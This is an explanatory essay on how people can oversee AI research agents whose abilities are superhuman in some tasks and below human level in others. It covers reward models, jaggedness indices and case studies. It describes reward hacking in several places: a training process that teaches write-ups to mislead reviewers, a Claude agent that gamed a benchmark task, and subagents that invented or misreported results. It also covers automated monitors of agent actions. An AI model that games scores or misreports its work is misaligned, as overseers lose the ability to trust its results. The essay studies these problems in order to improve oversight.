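# Overseeing AI research systems that are superhuman in some domains but not others

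## AI research systems and what it means to oversee them

An AI research system is an AI model that carries out research tasks such as proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and writing up the results. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text and code to produce both. Developers run it as an agent, which means that software executes the commands the model issues and returns the output. The model then uses that output to choose its next command, and this loop can run for hours. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable models, now use such agents throughout their own research, including research for their next models.

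Overseeing a research system means judging its work well enough to train the system on those judgements and to decide whether to rely on the work. Overseers have always had to do this for junior colleagues. Unlike a junior colleague, an AI research system is better than human experts at some research tasks and worse at others.

### One project from idea to write-up

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a taxonomy from the research institute Epoch AI to divide AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the study, building the code and datasets, running the experiments, analysing them, and communicating the findings. A small invented project shows what a system does in each phase.

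Suppose a chat model often gives false answers confidently, and a team wants fewer of them. A researcher decides the problem is worth spending a few days on and assigns it to the research system in a two-sentence prompt. The system plans to collect questions that the chat model gets wrong, pair each with the reply "I don't know", and train the chat model on the pairs. It builds a dataset of a few thousand pairs, writes the training script and starts the run. Twenty minutes later, it finds that the job has crashed for lack of memory, so it changes a setting and starts again. Then it asks the original and trained versions of the chat model the same 100 new questions and marks every reply against an answer key.

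The answer key gives the ground truth, which is the correct answer that someone can establish independently of the system and its overseers.

| Replies to 100 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 60 | 45 |
| False answer | 30 | 18 |
| "I don't know" | 10 | 37 |

The chat model's false answers have fallen by 40%, from 30 to 18, but it now attempts only 63 of the 100 questions, down from 90. Before the training, a third of its attempts were false, so if it had declined 27 more questions at random, it would still have given about 21 false answers. Answering fewer questions therefore accounts for 9 of the 12 false answers eliminated. The other 3 may reflect a new ability to tell what it knows from what it doesn't, but a difference of 3 on 100 questions could easily be luck.

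The system can now report only that "the method cuts false answers by 40%", or it can report everything in the previous paragraph. Both write-ups are accurate, but only the fuller one would help a team decide whether to use the method. The team can't use the answer key to identify the more helpful write-up, because the key covers the 100 questions and not the project's conclusion.

### Capabilities research and alignment research

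Capabilities research aims to make models able to do more, such as solve harder mathematics problems or write longer programs, while alignment research aims to make them behave as people intend. The invented project counts as alignment research because nobody intends a chat model to assert falsehoods, though a company might just as well fund it as product improvement. Many real projects also belong partly to both categories.

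Capabilities research tends to be easier to grade than alignment research. A capabilities team can often check whether its score rose on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with known answers. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic observes that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often means solving "fuzzier" problems, whose results are much harder to verify. But some alignment problems have a clear score, and choosing which capabilities experiment deserves a month of scarce computing power is a very fuzzy problem.

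Mistakes in capabilities research and alignment research also have different consequences. Developers usually discover a wrong capabilities result when their next model performs worse than they hoped, and they try again. A wrong alignment result can lead a company to trust an untrustworthy model, and there may be no visible failure until the company has acted on that trust.

Alignment work also gets the smaller share of computing power, at least where a company has published the split. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports Anthropic's estimates that, in one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for the part that AI drives. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that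 some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing.

### Supplying the training signal

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The model produces an output, the output receives a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. For many tasks nobody can write a program that computes a sensible reward, and reinforcement learning from human feedback gets round this by asking people. The model produces two responses to the same request and a person picks the better one, over and over, for many thousands of pairs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It assigns each response a number $r$, and developers fit the numbers so that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B comes out as

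$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Finally, reinforcement learning trains the original model with $r$ as its reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The reward model can then score millions of responses that no person reads. Everything it has learned about good and bad work comes from the choices people made, including their mistakes.

Suppose developers train the research system on people's choices between write-ups, such as these two from the invented project. Write-up A opens with "40% fewer false answers" and adds no explanation. Write-up B explains that most of the drop comes from the chat model answering less often, and that the remainder is too small to trust. B is better research, but to a reviewer with ten minutes, A looks like a strong result and B looks muddled. Across many such pairs, reviewers choose A seven times out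 of ten. The reward model therefore learns to give A a reward about 0.85 higher than B's (the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3), and reinforcement learning then makes write-ups like A more likely.

The three reviewers in ten who did the arithmetic shrink the gap in reward but don't reverse it, so training still favors the write-ups that the other seven preferred. The system doesn't need to want to deceive anyone. It learns to look right by reproducing what the winning write-ups had in common, which here is a large number at the top and no complications underneath. The next reviewer then has a harder job, because training has already selected for write-ups that get past reviewers.

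This kind of failure, in which a system raises its measured score without doing what its designers meant the score to measure, is called reward hacking. Automatic scores are vulnerable to it, as human reviewers are. In the experiment behind *Automated Alignment Researchers*, copies of Anthropic's model Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only the guidance of a much weaker one. One task asked the strong model to predict whether a piece of code was correct. One Claude agent realised that it could run the code against some tests and read off the answer. The answers were right, so a check against ground truth would have passed them, but they did nothing to show how a strong model can learn from a weak one. The researchers spotted the trick and disqualified the entry. Anthropic concludes that automated researchers need evaluations they cannot tamper with, and people who inspect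 both the results and the methods.

### Deciding which results to rely on

Once a system has produced a result, somebody has to decide whether to adopt the method, build the next project on the result, publish it, or throw it away. In the invented project, a team that relies on write-up A might release to millions of users a chat model that has mostly become reticent.

People can judge a system's work more carefully when deciding whether to rely on it than when training it. Training requires thousands of judgements, so each must take little time and effort. A team about to rely on a single important result can spend days checking it. It can read the code to see whether any of the 100 test questions ended up in the training data, redo the analysis from the raw replies, or have a second group repeat the experiment from scratch. These checks take time, though, and a team that repeats all of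 the system's work saves no effort by using it.

The large companies produce so much work that it is hard to extend such care beyond a few results. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor examines every action before it takes effect, and it blocked roughly one decision in 47,000 that month. A second automated system reviews the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. Anthropic built these monitors to catch threats, so they would not flag a write-up that draws the wrong conclusion from its own table, and somebody still has to read the work as research. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, some already feel that human review is becoming a bottleneck,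 and Anthropic now runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change.

### How much AI research these systems do

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take an experienced person several days. In mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human staff's working time. Running time measures effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the count.

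OpenAI's data on interventions is more informative about oversight. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours involved at least one human intervention. More complex tasks need more steering, so the multi-day tasks in the definition of the intern presumably need even more. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those tasks probably include much of the work that is hardest to judge, so the success rates describe the more checkable part of what agents do. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary.

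People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and very little of the text that the agents produce is high-level planning. In the invented project, the researcher would make this kind of judgment when deciding whether to spend a few days on false answers. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that such a system could also work on alignment.

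The first of three measurements in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is the extent to which AI builds its own next version. To measure this, Anthropic created a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy with no human in the loop). At AL3, the AI collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5.

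An AI that leads a quarter of the work is doing much more than writing code for it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. The same essay describes how employees progress from tasks others have specified ("The export button isn't working, please fix it"), to goals they work out how to reach themselves, to deciding which problems are worth working on. AL4 is roughly in the middle of that progression.

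Anthropic admits that the index has weaknesses. The company assembled it from Slack messages and other internal records, and no standard method exists for doing so. Business Today notes the further risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The scale also records who did the work but not how good it was.

Both companies measured themselves, using different methods, so their figures aren't comparable. Such evidence is typical of the field. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes public knowledge of the automation of AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

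A newer outside check of Anthropic measures the speed of progress rather than the share of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on November 5, 2026. Scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff told METR that research advances mainly through AI assistance rather than fully autonomous contributions, which is consistent with OpenAI's intervention figures and the empty top level of Anthropic's index.

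METR cautions that its benchmark composite may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, and promised an analysis by Anthropic in the following weeks.

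METR's findings include a reason to be wary of judging such work by impression. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated speedups of up to 12 times in their own work. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into them and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

In all these accounts, people remain in charge of AI research but do less and less of it themselves. HotHardware reports that at Anthropic, Claude can now execute a well-specified experiment with superhuman speed but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose. A reviewer of the invented project might be unable to write a training script as good as the system's, or even to follow all of it, yet might still be the only one to notice that the chat model had mostly learned to keep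 quiet. How can people supervise a system that is better than they are at part of the work and worse at the rest?

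## Uneven capability profiles and how they are measured

Overseers need to know which tasks an AI research system does better than people and which it does worse. A capability profile records this by listing the system's performance on each of many tasks alongside a stated human baseline. An uneven profile, which many researchers call "jagged", is above the human level on some tasks and below it on others.

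### Scoring a system against people

Raw scores don't make a profile, because 13 correct answers in a mathematics exam and 41% of a set of visual puzzles have no common scale. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, use the spread of human scores as the scale. These Google DeepMind researchers take the system's score $x_i$ on task $i$, subtract the human average $\mu_i$, and divide by the human standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how far people's scores typically lie from their average. They then clip the result at a limit $C$, which is 3 in their example, so that one extreme score can't dominate:

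$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right).$$

A value of +1 means the system scored one standard deviation above the human average. If human scores follow a bell curve, that is better than about 84% of people.

Their jaggedness index $J$ condenses the profile into one number, the standard deviation of the $N$ clipped scores around their own mean $\bar z'$:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i - \bar z'\right)^2}.$$

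$J$ is zero whenever the system is equally far from the human average on every task. A system can therefore have a perfectly smooth profile whether it is much worse or much better than people at everything.

Morris and colleagues give an example using two of Google's Gemini models and two tests. AIME is a 15-question American mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual reasoning puzzles.

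| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, questions right | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025, $z'$ | 0 | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles solved | 64.2% (22.8) | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1, $z'$ | 0 | −1.02 | +0.47 |
| Jaggedness index $J$ | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

These figures are meant only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to describe a model. The example also compares Gemini with two different groups of people. Students have to qualify for AIME, so its average already reflects expert performance, while the puzzle average comes from a much less selected group. Compared with adults in general, Gemini would look even better at mathematics, and its profile would look more uneven. A claim that a system is "above human level" therefore means little unless the comparison group is specified.

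### Domains, similar tasks and repeated attempts

Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability differs between mathematics and visual reasoning, and models' abilities also vary within science. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 155 open-ended scientific questions and counted how many distinct, coherent ideas each model could produce before it began to repeat itself or stopped making sense. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on condensed matter physics and less well on nanoscience. A version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on neuroscience and was weaker on fundamental physics. An overseer who knows about these differences can give each model the subjects it is good at.

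Uneven performance is harder to work around when the tasks look alike, because success on one is poor evidence about the next. The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants access to an AI system. The system substantially improved their performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar.

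A model can even show both strength and weakness in the same piece of work. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 to build a web application for practising chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote hundreds of lines of competent code to display a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the draggable pieces but would at least have checked that the puzzles worked. Mineault and colleagues think later models may well get this example right, but they worry that people can't predict which example will fail next.

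A system can also be uneven across attempts, managing a task often enough to impress but not often enough to rely on. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length it completes four times out of five. Suppose a system ran a constant risk $h$ of a fatal mistake in every minute of work. It would finish a task of length $t$ with probability $e^{-ht}$, and the ratio of its two horizons would be

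$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

Mineault and colleagues find that the 80% horizon has stayed at about 0.2 times the 50% horizon for leading models from GPT-4, released in 2023, to Anthropic's Mythos. Between those two models, the 50% horizon grew about 240-fold, from 4 minutes to about 16 hours. A ratio of 0.2 puts Mythos's 80% horizon at a little over three hours.

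A low ratio means that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it isn't a fault in itself. The human ratio is 0.04, and Mineault and colleagues attribute the difference to people's ability to notice that a long task is going wrong and recover. That explanation is plausible but tentative, because pooling the results of strong and weak workers, or of easy and hard tasks, also lowers the ratio, even if nobody recovers from a mistake.

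### Better than the experts and better than the checker

A system is superhuman in a domain when it is better than the best human experts at its tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't superhuman at AIME, because some students get every question right. But it correctly answers about 13 of the 15 questions, while the average entrant correctly answers about 6. An average entrant marking Gemini's paper without an answer key can't confirm many of the answers by solving the problems themselves, and may not be able to tell which two are wrong.

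The oversight problem therefore begins when the system becomes better than the person checking its work, which usually happens well before it becomes better than everyone. Morris and colleagues discuss comparing systems with the general adult population and with experts, but for oversight the useful comparison is with the person who will review the work. In the invented project on false answers, that person could interpret the table but perhaps couldn't follow the training script.

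Until a system surpasses the best experts, an organisation can find a more skilled person to check its work, though not for every result, because the best experts are few and have other work. After that, no better checker exists, and people need some other kind of help to judge the system's work. This need arises later on tasks where checking takes less skill than doing.

### A user who cannot see where the errors lie

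*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) calculates how much worse off unevenness leaves a user who knows how good a system is on average but not where it fails. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, places all tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer varies along the line as a Brownian motion, a random path on which the difference between the answers to two tasks has a variance equal to the distance between the tasks. Nearby tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, though even a small step can change the answer.

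The system knows the correct answer at certain points, scattered at random with an average density of $\lambda$ points per unit of length. Between two known points $x_i$ and $x_{i+1}$ it draws a straight line, which is the best guess available. Its expected squared error at a task $x$ in that gap is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x - x_i)(x_{i+1} - x)}{x_{i+1} - x_i}.$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Averaged over a gap of length $X$, it comes to $X/6$.

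A user's task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, because long gaps take up more of the line. Gans illustrates this with a bridge that has spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ metres. For randomly scattered points, the average gap has length $1/\lambda$, but the gap containing a user's task has an expected length of $2/\lambda$. The user's expected error is therefore $1/(3\lambda)$, twice the $1/(6\lambda)$ that the average gap length would suggest.

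Gans then gives the user a payoff of $1 - \sigma^2(x)/q$ for relying on the system and zero for doing without it. The tolerance $q$ is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to catch and low when they are costly. A "blind" user, who can't see $\sigma^2(x)$ for the task at hand, has to accept or refuse the system wholesale, and should accept only if

$$q \geq \frac{1}{3\lambda}.$$

A user who can see the error relies on the system only where $\sigma^2(x) \leq q$ and always gains something. At the threshold where blind reliance is worth nothing on average, Gans's formula puts the system's value to a user who can see the errors at about 0.34, a third of the value of a flawless system.

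For an overseer, the blind case is like receiving a stack of write-ups with no sign of which conclusions are unsound. Even partial information about where the errors are moves the overseer towards the better-informed case, and improving that information can be worth more than improving the system. Gans also considers users who learn a system's weak spots through experience, and finds that this learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways at once.

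Increasing $\lambda$, which represents adding training data or enlarging the model, shrinks all the gaps in proportion. Errors fall, but users still experience twice the error expected from the average gap. This result depends on the assumption that new knowledge is added at random. A developer who deliberately filled the long gaps would make the system more even, and Gans treats that as a separate kind of investment. Gans's model also contains no human comparison, so it describes how errors cluster but not whether they fall above or below the human level.

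Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, try to supply the kind of signal that Gans's blind user lacks. They argue that a weaker system with predictable failures is easier to deploy than a stronger one with unpredictable failures, because people know where to check the weaker system's work. When failures are unpredictable, an organisation must either review everything or accept a risk it can't estimate.

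One method scores each benchmark question from 0 to 5 on how heavily it draws on each of 18 capabilities, such as working memory, and estimates the level at which a system's performance breaks down. Its developers compare this to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres, which predicts the next jump better than knowing that they cleared 85% of past attempts. For now, the method is a way to choose tasks for a pilot. Another AI model assigns the scores, and the final suitability ratings account for how important each capability is to a job but not for whether the system has enough of it.

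### Research systems in late 2026

Mathematics is among the strongest areas for current AI systems, which are much weaker at open-ended research. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15 on AIME, so the test has almost no room left to measure improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts among the year's results.

In the benchmark from *Into the Unknown* (2026), agents write a follow-up to each of 15 recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. An agent has to choose a direction, run the experiments and submit a paper with all its working files. An AI judge first checks the integrity of the research, including whether the reported numbers match the recorded outputs, then whether the submission is complete and whether it would satisfy a scientist in the field. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that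 nine agents produced 135 papers, of which 21 passed the integrity check and none passed all three checks. Failing a single criterion fails the whole stage, so a rejected paper may still contain a good deal of sound work.

AI reviewers found a similar pattern in five agent-written papers discussed in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average of 4.4 out of 5 for correctness, 3.0 for novelty and 2.3 for clarity. A second model, Muse Wonder, gave lower scores but ranked the three qualities in the same order. Neither exercise scored human papers for comparison, and both relied on AI models for these judgments.

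### Two research questions, six days each

In the most detailed study of open-ended AI research so far, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used human experts as graders. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. An author of the original paper then reviewed the result as a conference submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training, and the reviewer has spent months on the same question.

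One question was whether researchers can break down a language model's persona, its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control each by adjusting the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that, without access to the correct answers, raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes materially less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for running costs, separate credits for experiments, and full use of a computer and the internet. It had five days, which the team extended by one.

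The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed computing jobs, ran hundreds of experiments, obtained reviews from outside AI tools by web and email, and typeset complete papers. The team stepped in to patch a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline, and to ask for a more readable rewrite. Beforehand, the team had surveyed 11 collaborators who study these systems for a living, and 9 wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

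Both papers failed anyway: on a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the detector paper scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". The detector agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours on the basis of small tests. With 110 hours left, it argued that no such detector could exist, an inference that its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Both reviewers still thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

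From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identify five failings:

- The agents misjudged what publishable research requires, and relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets.
- They responded to criticism of a design by adding caveats, without changing the design.
- They made small corrections but never abandoned a failing approach and started again.
- They managed their resources badly and left more than half of their running budget unspent.
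- They lost track of instructions, including the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected both papers unread.

The persona agent, for example, planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after 5.

The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the flaws that the experts later raised, but listed them among numerous minor complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight. This is weak evidence that AI systems can already judge research better than they can produce it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

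The logs contained no significant reward hacking. Subagents, which are copies that handle part of the work, invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft. The agents' weakness here was judgement rather than honesty, at least in work that two experts and a team of log readers examined closely.

Two papers can't establish how agents do on AI research in general. The reviewers were co-authors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They reran the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and most of the failings recurred. That agent did find a real dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days.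 The team has not yet tested newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

The human comparison also favours people, because the original researchers worked for months and used far more computing power. In the study, the agents did worse than a specialist team with those advantages. It is unknown how they compare with a single researcher on the same deadline, because nobody asked one to answer either question in six days for $3,000.

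### Whether profiles will even out

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they acknowledge the view that it is temporary, because a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacked. Their own example, in which Gemini's index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 in one generation, seems to support this view, although the ceiling on the AIME exam guaranteed much of the fall. Full marks on AIME correspond to a $z'$ of 2.50. To stay as far ahead of its improved visual reasoning as before, Gemini 3 Pro would have needed about 18 correct answers, and the exam has only 15 questions. Once the test for a system's best subject is saturated, the index falls as scores in other subjects rise, even if the system's underlying lead in its best subject is still growing.

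The evidence that progress makes profiles more uneven isn't strong either. Mathur and colleagues found that stronger models varied more from question to question, with many ideas on some and few on others. But counts with no upper limit, like their count of ideas, tend to spread out as their average rises. Their models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Mineault and colleagues argue that abilities improve fastest where training data and measures of success are plentiful, and stall where both are scarce. This is a reason to expect unevenness to persist for a while. Mathematics has plenty of both, while deciding to abandon a failing project leaves little written record to learn from. They propose supplying the missing data by recording how people think, for example through eye movements and spoken reasoning. If that works, capability profiles could become more even.

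Even then, abilities would pass the human level at different times. Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the human average in mathematics but below it in visual reasoning, and only the next generation was above it in both. Suppose two abilities are $d$ standard deviations apart and both rise by $r$ standard deviations a year. The weaker one then reaches the human level $d/r$ years after the stronger. A smaller gap shortens this period, but only $d = 0$ eliminates it. During this period, overseers have to work with a system that is above the human level in one ability and below it in the other. Afterwards, the profile may be smooth, with $J = 0$, and the system may be better than its checkers at every task they have to check.

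## Why a "human-level" researcher is already superhuman in part

The people who first planned to automate alignment research wanted a roughly human-level system whose work human researchers could still follow. That level is hard to reach when a system's abilities are uneven. By the time the system is good enough at every part of research, it is likely to be far better than people at some parts. Before then, its overseers receive both superhuman and subhuman work from it.

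### The plan for an automated alignment researcher

In March 2022 Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, published *A minimal viable product for alignment*. A minimal viable product is the simplest version of something that is worth using, and Leike's was an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. He argued that people might never solve the whole alignment problem by themselves, but they could build a system that helps them do it. The system wouldn't need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. Leike also found it much easier to recognise a promising alignment idea than to come up with one, so he wondered what the best of 100 machine-generated ideas would look like, or the best of a million.

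OpenAI took up the idea in July 2023, when it formed a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes the goal as "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to run this researcher and align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The company allowed four years for the work and set aside 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to use AI to help judge the researcher's work during training, and to search its behaviour and internal workings for problems. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to see whether these techniques caught them.

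In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Leike told host Daniel Filan that he expected a "human-level" system to have a different mix of skills from a person's. He said language models were already vastly better than people at translation and at knowing facts, but significantly worse at arithmetic. He therefore pictured handing over one type of task at a time across the whole team, rather than replacing researchers one by one. On the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, he again described to Rob Wiblin a system better than people in some ways and much worse in others, though he was still aiming for one about as smart as the best alignment researchers. Models' weak spots have changed since then, but their abilities are still uneven.

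In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives Leike's phrase "alignment MVP" a stricter meaning: a system that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. A system meets this standard only when its weakest research ability matches theirs, so it will surpass them in some others unless all its abilities are at the same level.

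### The argument by premises

The argument that overseers will face such a mixture has four premises:

1. Research consists of many different tasks, from choosing a question to writing up the answer.
2. An AI system's ability varies from task to task, and its abilities reach the human level at different times.
3. An AI system speeds up research enormously only if it does nearly all of these tasks.
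4. An ability that has reached the human level keeps improving while the others catch up.

Developers who want the enormous speed-up therefore have to keep improving a system until the weakest ability that research requires reaches the human level. By then, its stronger abilities are far above that level. Before that point, the system produces some work above the human level and some below it, often in the same project.

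A system that is human-level on average must be better than people at some tasks and worse at others, unless it matches them on every task.

Research consists of different tasks, and ability can vary across them. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, for example, are strong at engineering but poor at research judgement. We can calculate whether large gains need nearly full automation and how far ahead the strong abilities get, but the answers depend on our assumptions.

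### How much of the work the system has to do

Amdahl's law, a rule from parallel computing, relates the speed-up of a whole job to the speed-up of one part. Suppose a research project takes a person one unit of time. An AI system takes over a share $f$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast, while the person does the rest at the old speed. The project now takes $(1-f) + f/s$, so the speed-up is

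$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s} < \frac{1}{1-f}.$$

However fast the system is, the speed-up can't exceed $1/(1-f)$, because the person's share takes as long as before.

| Share of the work the system does | Speed-up if the system is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if it is 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

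Leike told Filan that he would want the system to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because output could then grow 10, 100 or 1,000 times. But if the system is only 10 times as fast as a person, going from 99% to 99.9% raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9 times. Automating the last tasks makes a large difference only when the system is extremely fast at all the others.

The table shows shares of time, so automating many tasks can still have little effect. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a project in which reviewing the literature and generating hypotheses take up 5% of the schedule. Doing both 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

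Oversight also takes human time. Suppose the system does 99% of a project instantly, but checking its work takes a person 5% of the time that doing it by hand would have taken. The person now spends 1% of the original time on the remaining tasks and almost 5% on checking, so the maximum speed-up falls from 100-fold to about 17-fold. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, includes similar oversight work in a simple model of people working with AI. The model assumes that a fixed fraction of the decisions in a task are new to the AI and need human judgement, and that the effort of specifying the task, verifying the result and correcting errors grows with the size of the task. Liang finds no regime in which human effort grows smoothly but more slowly than the task. Developers who want a 100-fold speed-up therefore need checking that takes almost no human time, or they need to leave most of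 the work unchecked.

Nobody knows how large the human share has to be. *AI's most important number has never been measured* points out that the published estimates come from studies of how people currently spend their time, and that none measures the minimum the work requires. If much of that time is spent out of habit, the limit is higher than these studies imply.

Strength in one task can also make up for weakness in another, which Amdahl's law doesn't account for. A system that chose experiments brilliantly might need half as many, saving time even if each took as long as before to code and run. A contributor to the forum discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* accepts this but maintains that the slowest step can still hold up a complex process. The contributor also reads the milestones in *AI 2027*, a forecast of how AI might automate its own development,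 as describing the weakest ability that matters. On this reading, a "superhuman coder" has to beat every human engineer at every engineering task, including its worst. So the premise is too strong if it means that AI must do every task, but a 100-fold gain is hard to imagine if people still have to do a tenth of the work.

### How far ahead the stronger abilities get

Suppose a system's coding reaches the human level 18 months before its judgement about research directions does. Suppose also that the length of coding project it can handle doubles every 4 months. When its judgement catches up, its coding will have advanced by a factor of

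$$2^{18/4} = 2^{4.5} \approx 22.6.$$

If the system could at first complete a one-day project as well as an expert, it can now complete a project that would take the expert about a month of working days. These numbers are assumptions, but the doubling time is plausible. Time horizon grew 240-fold between GPT-4 and Mythos, which is about eight doublings in roughly three years, or one every four and a half months.

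The factor depends heavily on both the lead and the doubling time. Cutting the lead from 18 months to 6 lowers the factor from 22.6 to 2.8, and keeping the 18-month lead but lengthening the doubling time to 8 months lowers it to 4.8. A factor of 22.6 also doesn't mean each line of code is 22.6 times better. Some abilities have a ceiling, such as a perfect score on an exam, and an ability learned by imitating people might level off near the best of them. The premise holds for abilities that still have room to grow and a training signal that doesn't depend on human examples. Much of coding qualifies, because a computer can run the code and test it.

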